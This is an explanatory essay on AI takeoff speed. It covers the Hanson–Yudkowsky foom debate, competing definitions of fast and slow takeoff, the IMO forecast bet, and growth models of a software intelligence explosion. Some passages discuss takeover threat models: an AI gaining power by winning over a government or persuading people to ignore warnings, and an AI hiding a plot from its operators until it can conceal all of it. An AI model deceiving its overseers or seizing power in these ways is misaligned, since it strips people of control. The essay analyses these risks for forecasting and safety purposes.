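Hanson based his expectations on how innovation usually goes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that progress is rarely "lumpy", meaning it seldom comes in a few large steps. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, and the biggest single advances in locomotives account for little of their total improvement. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he argued that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A reader replied that the first two tend to go together, since an AI able to improve itself would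 also advance quickly. If so, treating those two as separate coincidences makes a foom look less likely than it is.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to restate the dispute in terms that evidence could bear on. Its main idea is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional mental work an AI gains by using mental work to improve itself, whether through better software or more and faster computers.

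He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The number *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. When *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, and when it is above 1 the reaction grows exponentially. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same *k* and no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delays matter for AI too, because an AI that improves its own software can use the improvement at once, but one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

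Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- In a "fizzle", *k* is below 1. Returns might grow only as the logarithm of the work invested, for example. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work then gains about 6.908 units. If it reinvests those as well, it gains 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In a "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. Growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the work. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
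- In an "explosion", *k* is well above 1 without any long delays, and one AI pulls far ahead.

Yudkowsky favoured the explosion, largely because of human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain does not seem to become drastically harder as the brain gets better. An AI could also use its intelligence to design its successors, which evolution could not do with the brains it produced. The evolutionary record is some evidence against a fizzle, but it comes from a single lineage, and Yudkowsky accepts that the selection pressure for intelligence had probably increased. He also concedes that the steps that were hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers, and vice versa.

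The ratio *k* is easier to work with than recalcitrance because its input and output are measured in the same unit. If a laboratory spends 1,000 researcher-hours improving its AI, and the improved AI then does an extra 1,200 researcher-hours of comparable work, *k* is 1.2, however intelligence is defined. One such result would not show that the next round will go as well. Later models estimate these returns from data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether software progress alone could sustain the loop without new chips.

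Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its growth curves, say which ones history had already ruled out, and state its remaining assumptions. He noticed that no evidence could ever defeat the argument that a superintelligence might find sources of power nobody has thought of, and said that his own case did not rely on it. He also shifted a little towards Hanson's view. Chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, which made a world of many cooperating AIs seem "not completely unthinkable" to him.

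### How the predictions turned out

Neither man gave a date for the transition they were debating, so the absence of a foom by 2026 is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky. But both made predictions about how AI would develop before then. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn searched about 700 pages of the debate for these predictions and scored them in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by asking which man's view made the outcome more surprising. The table lists the main predictions, with outcomes up to 2026.

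| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is hand-coding facts promising? | No | Yes | No |
| Will AI or simulated brains come first? | AI | Brains, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| Can AIs reuse what others have learned? | Only with difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Yes, routinely |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, though companies now publish less |
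| What drives progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | All three, with vast computing power |
| Does AI need human knowledge? | It can skip much of it | Yes | Not for Go, but language models do |
| How many insights does it take? | A few | Many, mostly small | Many small ones, on one fairly simple design |

Yudkowsky's clearest success concerned Cyc, a project to build AI by typing in millions of facts by hand. Hanson admired the size of its database. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English names in it with random symbols and seeing what the program could still do. This is McDermott's old test with G0034. Yudkowsky expected Cyc to keep a little logic and arithmetic but no knowledge of the world. Today's leading AI systems learn from data and don't need Cyc.

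Hanson did better on sharing. Most developers now use neural networks, largely of the same type, the transformer. They adapt one model's learned representations for another task, and can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights. 1a3orn counts the sharing of content and of improvements as separate successes. But both follow from designs having converged, so together they count for less than two independent successes would.

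Hanson was also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but anyone who relied on it would have been astonished by the growth in computation used for leading training runs, which doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. Yudkowsky was right that algorithms matter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for nearly half of the doublings in effective compute over the past decade.

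The evidence on whether AI systems need human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view. Hanson replied that his own view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without human knowledge. Language models, which are much more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

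1a3orn thought Hanson had done slightly better, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear Hanson win. Yudkowsky disagrees. He says Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains, so a system as simple and general as the language model GPT-3 fits Yudkowsky's view far better. 1a3orn searched the debate for a clear prediction like this and found only the related claim that human-level AI would be able to do many different jobs. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suspected that Hanson would not accept some of the readings of his views either. Another remarked that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still dispute how it turned out after its time has passed.

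In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson observed that the new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. He took both as evidence against a foom, but only weak evidence, because he thought advanced AI was still a long way off. He conceded that architecture seemed to substantially influence performance.

Hanson's timing now looks much worse than his views on sharing. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. By the end of 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who two months earlier had expected useful AI agents to take another decade, felt that his profession was being transformed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes Karpathy's change of mind as typical of a wider one. Hanson's remark about self-improvement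 is also out of date, since AI companies now use the same coding agents to build new models. So far the improvement has come from large organisations of people and machines, which is closer to what Hanson described than to a brain in a basement.

Neither man foresaw the route AI took. Developers trained fairly simple networks to predict text, at enormous expense, and got systems that could discuss almost any subject years before they could contribute much to AI research. Yudkowsky has since said he did not expect capabilities to grow so far without self-improvement, and that he therefore finds a period of powerful AI before any foom more plausible. Neither predicted that a few very rich companies would lead the field with similar products. The field is far more concentrated than the broad economy Hanson described, but its leaders have stayed much closer together than Yudkowsky expected.

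Protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, fits neither account well. In the scenario from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an AI solves it only after greatly improving itself, then uses the solution to build molecular machines. In fact, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised program that did not improve itself, largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020. It beat its rivals by a wide margin, which is the sort of large, sudden advance that Hanson considers rare. But within a year an academic group published a program that nearly matched it, as he would have expected.

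## Fast and slow takeoff

Hanson expected world output to double every few months, but people came to call his view a "slow" takeoff because "fast" had come to mean Yudkowsky's foom. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen ways people have used these and similar terms.

Most of the definitions concern one of four questions: how long takeoff lasts, how smooth it is, when it begins, and how far ahead the leading project gets. The answers can vary independently. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach human level in 2070 and become superintelligent over the following six months, with no sudden jumps and with ten companies roughly level throughout. If someone calls that takeoff "fast" or "slow", the listener has to guess which of the four questions they are answering.

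### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or grows just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year. If output never doubles within a year, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff".

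Here are two invented series for world output. Both start at 100 and reach 1,250 nine years later.

| Year | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 106 |
| 4 | 140 | 113 |
| 6 | 225 | 119 |
| 7 | 340 | 123 |
| 8 | 600 | 127 |
| 9 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

Series A is a slow takeoff. Output doubles between years 2 and 6, and it first doubles within a single year between years 8 and 9. Series B is a fast takeoff, because output grows by 3% a year for eight years and then almost tenfold in one. In a slow takeoff, the four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise nearly every takeoff would count as slow, since a year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it doubles.

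The definition passes the restatement test, and people who use it can make predictions that might fail. But takeoffs that would feel much the same can fall on opposite sides of the line. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI can replace people completely, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 100 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, raising the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output is about 1, so the total almost doubles over those four years, and a little growth in human output makes the takeoff slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 50 to 200. The total rises by only about half over the four years before that, so the takeoff is fast.

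Someone who appears to be Christiano replied that he now put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from 30%. Almost all of that probability was for takeoffs close to the line between fast and slow, and he gave less than 10% to the abrupt jump most people imagine. He also thought takeoff would probably be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how much value they give to AI research, which is a serious weakness of the distinction on the measurement test.

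Price statistics could cause a similar problem. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper without changing the price of the rest. The basket now costs $55. If AI instead made that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over $50. Statisticians who measure output with a fixed basket would therefore miss most of the difference between a large advance and an enormous one.

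Under this definition, people who expect superintelligence very soon also almost have to predict a fast takeoff. Suppose superintelligence makes world output double during 2030. For the takeoff to be slow, output would have to double between the start of 2026 and the start of 2030. If it grows by 3% in 2026, it must then grow by about 25% a year for three years. Anyone who expects superintelligence on that schedule but finds such growth implausible has to predict a fast takeoff, even if they expect AI to improve smoothly.

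### Why a slow takeoff can come sooner

Christiano wrote that if takeoff is slow, AI will change the world more and start doing so earlier. Output is higher in series A than in series B in every year between the first and the last. Useful early AI can also make superintelligence arrive sooner. Suppose that reaching it would take 20 years of research at today's pace. If AI doesn't help researchers until the very end, they need all 20 years. If AI help makes research 10% faster each year than the year before, they finish in the twelfth year.

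Yudkowsky called Christiano's wording disingenuous in a published transcript of their discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually think AI is further away from having large effects. Both men have a point. For a given amount of remaining research, a gradual takeoff arrives earlier. But many people expect a gradual takeoff because they think each improvement will be hard to make, which is also a reason to expect a long wait.

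Raymond Arnold (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that he had long taken "slow" to mean that takeoff would last longer. He thought specialists had wasted a great deal of time arguing because of the word, and he expected it to mislead policymakers into thinking they had more years to prepare. He preferred "smooth" and "sharp", but would accept "hard" and "soft". His only objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" was that they have too many syllables for people to keep using them. Others have proposed "gradual" and "sudden".

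"Smooth" and "sharp" seem the best of these, because they describe the shape of the curve and little else. "Hard takeoff" is an older name for Yudkowsky's scenario, so it also suggests a single leader. "Continuous" can mean that AI develops roughly as past trends would suggest, but economic growth has itself sped up in the past, so whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends on which trend one extends. No pair of adjectives covers all four questions. One reader of Arnold's post suggested describing takeoff as rapid or gradual and its onset as soon or late, which at least separates two of them.

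### Calendar time and the share of tasks

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A takeoff starts when a system is roughly at the human level and ends when the system is far more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He chose these bands by how much time governments and other institutions would have to react. The bands are easy to understand, but it would be hard to agree on when a takeoff had started or ended. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

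Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) defines takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks AI could readily do, instead of by human-level AI. Takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends when it could readily do all of them. The table gives his probabilities, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. The last column shows what they would be if his median estimate of the computation needed to train an AGI with 2020 algorithms were 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶.

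| Takeoff lasts less than | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research only | Across the economy, with easier AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff is slower in the column for AI research because it is measured from an earlier starting point. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before most other work. By the time AI could do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up its own development. Two people who agree completely about what will happen could therefore give different lengths for takeoff if they measure from different points.

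Davidson also found that a takeoff can be both smooth and short. He gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if AI improves without a sudden jump. AI may already be improving very quickly when it reaches the 20% mark, and the step from there to 100% may be small. But machines may be able to do many tasks long before they can do the rest. He notes that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, most of them connected with farming, without coming close to a machine that could do everything.

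The measure's percentages mean little until somebody fixes the list of tasks, so Davidson weights tasks by their value in a particular year. The words "could readily" are harder to apply, because researchers have to judge what AI would do if firms adopted it. Davidson needs this wording to measure what AI can do separately from its effect on the economy. If people manage to make AI safe, he expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years, but he expects firms to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%.

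Suppose AI could do 20% of tasks in January 2030 and all of them in January 2032, and became superintelligent in Bostrom's strong sense in June 2032. Suppose also that world output grew by 3% a year until 2033 and then doubled within a year. This takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's bands, because it took five months. It would have taken two years by Davidson's measure, a little less than his median, and would count as fast by Christiano's definition.

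### Could AI take control before output rises?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it will probably come before growth in output speeds up. To raise output noticeably, firms have to build factories, test products and deal with regulators. An AI that wanted power might only need to win over a government, or persuade people to keep ignoring warnings about it. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still plan strategy for a political faction.

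Kokotajlo compares this with European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but the growth of world output did not pick up much until around 1850. One reply was that Europe was already growing unusually fast by 1700. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards, since a population growing at that rate increases more than 4,000-fold in 6,000 years. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the leading countries would be a better measure than world output, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

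Christiano wasn't persuaded by the wider argument. He expects firms to develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they could put each generation of AI to work before a much better one arrived. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the economy, though he calls this figure especially shaky. He estimates that AI would need to automate only about 6% of cognitive tasks to add that much, and he expects it to be able to do more than 60% before it could take over. Developers will also be training AI to do valuable work and hopefully trying to stop it from seizing power.

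These replies make Kokotajlo's order of events less likely but don't rule it out, so a government shouldn't wait for the growth figures before it acts. His objection shows that Christiano's definition may be a poor warning system, not that it is unclear. Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the features that matter for safety, such as whether smaller failures come first, whether many different AI systems exist, and whether people are alarmed. He admits that this is less precise, and two people could easily disagree about whether a slow takeoff had happened.

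In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander starts from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives separate probabilities for how long several later steps will take, instead of choosing a single measure of takeoff speed. His median is four years until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years until AI actually does half of knowledge work. He therefore expects AI to surpass the best human minds before firms finish adopting human-level AI. That forecast would be hard to express as "fast" or "slow". His median for the point of no return is also ten years, but he calls that number "hand-wavey".

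### The debate of 2021

Christiano's main argument for a slow takeoff is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will have almost as large an effect on the world. Economic growth would then have to pass through 30% a year on its way to 3,000%. Yudkowsky replied to the essay in September 2021 that he didn't expect 3,000% growth at any stage. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling of world output would come first.

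Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but disagreed that its effects would be almost as large. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but it wasn't almost as useful at that point. The Wright brothers' earlier aircraft weren't just slightly slower versions of their first airplane. An AI that can hide only 95% of a plot from its operators has good reason to do nothing, but one that can hide all of it may act. Yudkowsky also thought regulation would keep early AI from having much economic effect. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that nearly all the remaining delay was bureaucratic.

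Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about chimpanzees. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but nothing like 10% of our impact. Christiano's explanation was that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will select AI systems for it. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that AI might develop differently, not that it will. Human evolution suggests that a fairly small change to a brain can produce many new abilities at once, and engineers might come across a similar change.

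Yudkowsky's examples show that gradual technical progress can have sudden effects, but not how often this happens, and the Wright brothers are easier to remember than the many products that improved a little every year. Christiano has the stronger case about what usually happens, but his argument depends on AI following the usual pattern. Yudkowsky's view is also harder to test in advance, because if output should stay on trend until the world ends, ordinary growth figures can never count against it.

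### The Olympiad forecasts

The two men therefore looked for a disagreement that would be settled sooner, and found it hard to find one. The clearest came out of an exchange in November 2021 and was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils with six very hard problems. A contestant usually needs to solve five of them for a gold medal, though in some years four are enough.

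Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025, about twice the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at the time. Christiano first said less than 4%. He then looked through past papers, found that gold was easier to get than he had remembered, and raised his estimate to 8%. He kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the year's most difficult problem. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the forecasts and what Christiano would conclude from each result.

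In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system, solved four of the six problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that their experimental language models had each solved five, just enough for gold. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its system had followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

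The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two men equally on such questions should now, with no other evidence, give odds of 2 to 1 that Yudkowsky is the better guide. If AI had failed to win gold, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91, and Christiano would have gained very little. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and Yudkowsky would have gained more credit if he had given it a higher probability before the result.

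One forecaster can give an event twice the probability another does for reasons other than their theories of takeoff. Christiano said in advance that the forecasts mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extend, and companies had invested little in machines that prove theorems, so a sudden advance there would show little about fields where they invest heavily. One reader thought most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, though they didn't all share Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. Another, who had been on the jury of a similar contest, expected programs to solve most of the geometry problems by brute calculation.

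Even so, Christiano planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if AI won gold. That shift requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 (from odds of 3 to 7 to even odds), which is higher than the ratio of Yudkowsky's forecast probability of gold to Christiano's. Given Christiano's reasons for caution, the shift looks too large.

The way AI reached gold doesn't favour a sudden takeoff either. Going from four problems to five in a year is steady progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. If the exam had been slightly different, the systems might have missed gold without being any less capable. Their failure on the sixth problem also fits Christiano's 4% forecast, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for the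 hardest problem, so we can't calculate a ratio.

AI revenue may be a better guide to takeoff speed than Olympiad medals. One argument from 2023 assumes that, on the fast view, AI's yearly revenue just before takeoff could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. On the slow view, revenue will exceed $10 trillion before takeoff. Once revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps are ruled out, and the likelihood ratio is 3/2 in favour of a slow takeoff. At $100 billion it is 3, which is more than the Olympiad result gave Yudkowsky. A defender of the fast view objected that his theory implied nothing about revenue, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly a radioactive substance decays. The objection is fair in that a critic had chosen the range for him, but if he won't name his own range, he can't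 claim support from the revenue figures either.

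## Growth models of an intelligence explosion

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff largely by analogy with reactors, aircraft and chimpanzees. Economists have long used data to study a related question, whether progress speeds up, holds steady or slows down when people's inventions help them invent more. In the past few years, researchers have adapted the economists' equations to AI that does AI research.

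### From human researchers to AI researchers

Most of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which ^ marks a power:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because some researchers repeat each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

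The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate halves every time technology doubles. An industry can then keep growing at the same rate only by hiring more and more researchers, as the chip companies did.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into Jones's equation, and collecting the constants into *c*, gives

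d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of *c* × *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder problems that remain divide it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | λ/β | 1 + λ − β | Second doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
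|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.15 years | 20.2 years |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.81 years | 4.7 years |

The table has two middle columns because writers use the letter *r* for both quantities. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for λ/β, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is the same under both definitions, since both quantities pass 1 exactly when λ passes β. But one forecaster could quote an *r* of 1.6 and another an *r* of 1.3 when both are describing the bottom row of the table. From here on, *r* means λ/β.

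### Estimates of r

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how quickly software improved in some field with how quickly research effort grew. If effort doubled ten times while efficiency doubled fourteen times, *r* is about 1.4. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated roughly that value for computer vision in a 2024 study that Eth and Davidson drew on. In 2025, Davidson used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would taper off at the bottom of that range and accelerate sharply at the top.

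Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval is entirely above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38.

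They acknowledge that their data are limited. A count of papers about language misses some of the effort behind language models, because many of these models use "residual connections", a design inspired by work in computer vision. For the output, they had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what these estimates would imply if AI had fully automated AI research. They averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 8.5 doublings, the growth rate is ten times its original level. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates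 of software progress suggest, reaching that level takes about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is suspicious, though, because it implies that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, when duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone. But the 17-month forecast also depends on the difference between λ and β. If we halve both numbers, *r* stays the same but the difference falls to 0.195, and the same tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months. That would still be very fast, but knowing that *r* is about 1.4 isn't enough to choose between the two forecasts.

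### Chips, training runs and parallel work

The calculation also leaves out computing power. AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and in a software-only explosion the supply of chips hardly grows. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that includes chips, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They estimated continuously compounded annual growth rates of 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. They gave computing power a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. Total research input then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, so *r* is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

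That estimate covers a period when chips and staff were both growing. If only the AI workforce grows, research input grows just a third as fast as it would if both did, so *r* has to be divided by three. This lowers even the highest earlier estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6, so on these assumptions there is no software-only explosion.

The weight of two-thirds need not stay fixed, however. A larger or cleverer workforce might learn more from each experiment, or it might sit idle waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines which is more likely, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, computing and labour are good substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they are almost perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve almost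 nothing without extra chips. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what works in the largest models from experiments on small ones.

Between these extremes, a shortage of chips would limit the acceleration without preventing it. Economists often use a number, ρ, to describe how well labour and computing substitute for each other. It is zero in Ho and Whitfill's calculation and becomes more negative as the two become worse substitutes. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* shows that if ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights on labour and computing, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 for a ρ of −0.2 and 2 for a ρ of −1. A 30-fold acceleration would compress a year of software progress into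 twelve days, and a twofold one would compress it into six months.

Critics of the formula reply that computing power per researcher has already changed by several orders of magnitude without either computing power or the number of researchers becoming a hard limit. This reply is weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, because those models have grown along with the supply of chips.

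Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues report that a large run can last three months or more. AI researchers could keep improving a model after its main training, or find methods that need shorter runs, but nobody knows how much either would help. Some other research tasks may also be hard to automate, and there is little evidence about which ones.

Jones's equation also puts no limit on how much work people can do in parallel. It implies that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, but no number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. This matters because automation could enlarge the workforce enormously. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, if such systems need no more computing power than today's. Economists have checked the equation against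 economies that grow by a few per cent a year.

The objections about chips, time and parallel work are all reasons to expect a smaller explosion, but some of the omissions are reasons to expect a larger one. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), guess that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

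Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop can already sustain acceleration, before AI has automated everything. They add up two effects of a 1% gain in software efficiency. The first is its direct effect on further discoveries, 1 − β in Jones's equation. The second is that the gain makes AI more capable, so AI finds improvements faster. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if the two effects together speed up discovery by more than 1%. With full automation and *L* = *kA*, the second effect is λ, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

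They then restate the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, so that each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From what companies have reported about their engineers, they estimate that each point has added roughly 9% since coding agents came out, and they think this figure has been rising. If it stayed at 9% as models improved, that would be evidence against an imminent explosion, which makes this one of the few versions of the idea that a sceptic could use.

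### Faster than exponential is not infinite

"Intelligence explosion" has two meanings in this literature. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that become infinite at a finite date. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. In the standard equation the two occur together, because any exponent above 1 makes *A* infinite at a finite date. With Chan and colleagues' figures, *A* would become infinite after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold acceleration.

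Ord shows that this link comes from the form of the equation. Suppose d*A*/d*t* is *A* × log *A* instead of *A* raised to a power. This might happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. The growth rate then keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential, but *A* is finite at every date. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil had proposed the same form, which produces his double exponential.

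Ord calls growth "singular" if it reaches infinity at a finite date. If d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), the time *A* takes to grow from its starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*), which adds up the time needed for each small step upwards. Growth is singular only if this integral is finite. It is infinite for *A* × log *A* but finite for *A* × (log *A*)^1.01, although the two functions differ by less than 3% even when *A* is a million.

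Research isn't continuous, because an AI has to finish an improvement before the improved system can start on the next one. Ord calls the time each improvement takes the generation time. Singular growth requires infinitely many improvements in a finite time. If each one takes a month, there are only twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is.

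In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how computing speed could become infinite in a finite time. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of designing the next generation. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time computers would be infinitely fast.

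Now suppose that nobody can design and build a new generation of computers in less than three months.

| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum loop time | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |

The two columns are the same for three years and nine months. After that, the second grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year. If the shortest possible loop were one year instead of three months, speeds would only double each year, so the minimum matters a great deal even to someone who never expected speeds to become infinite.

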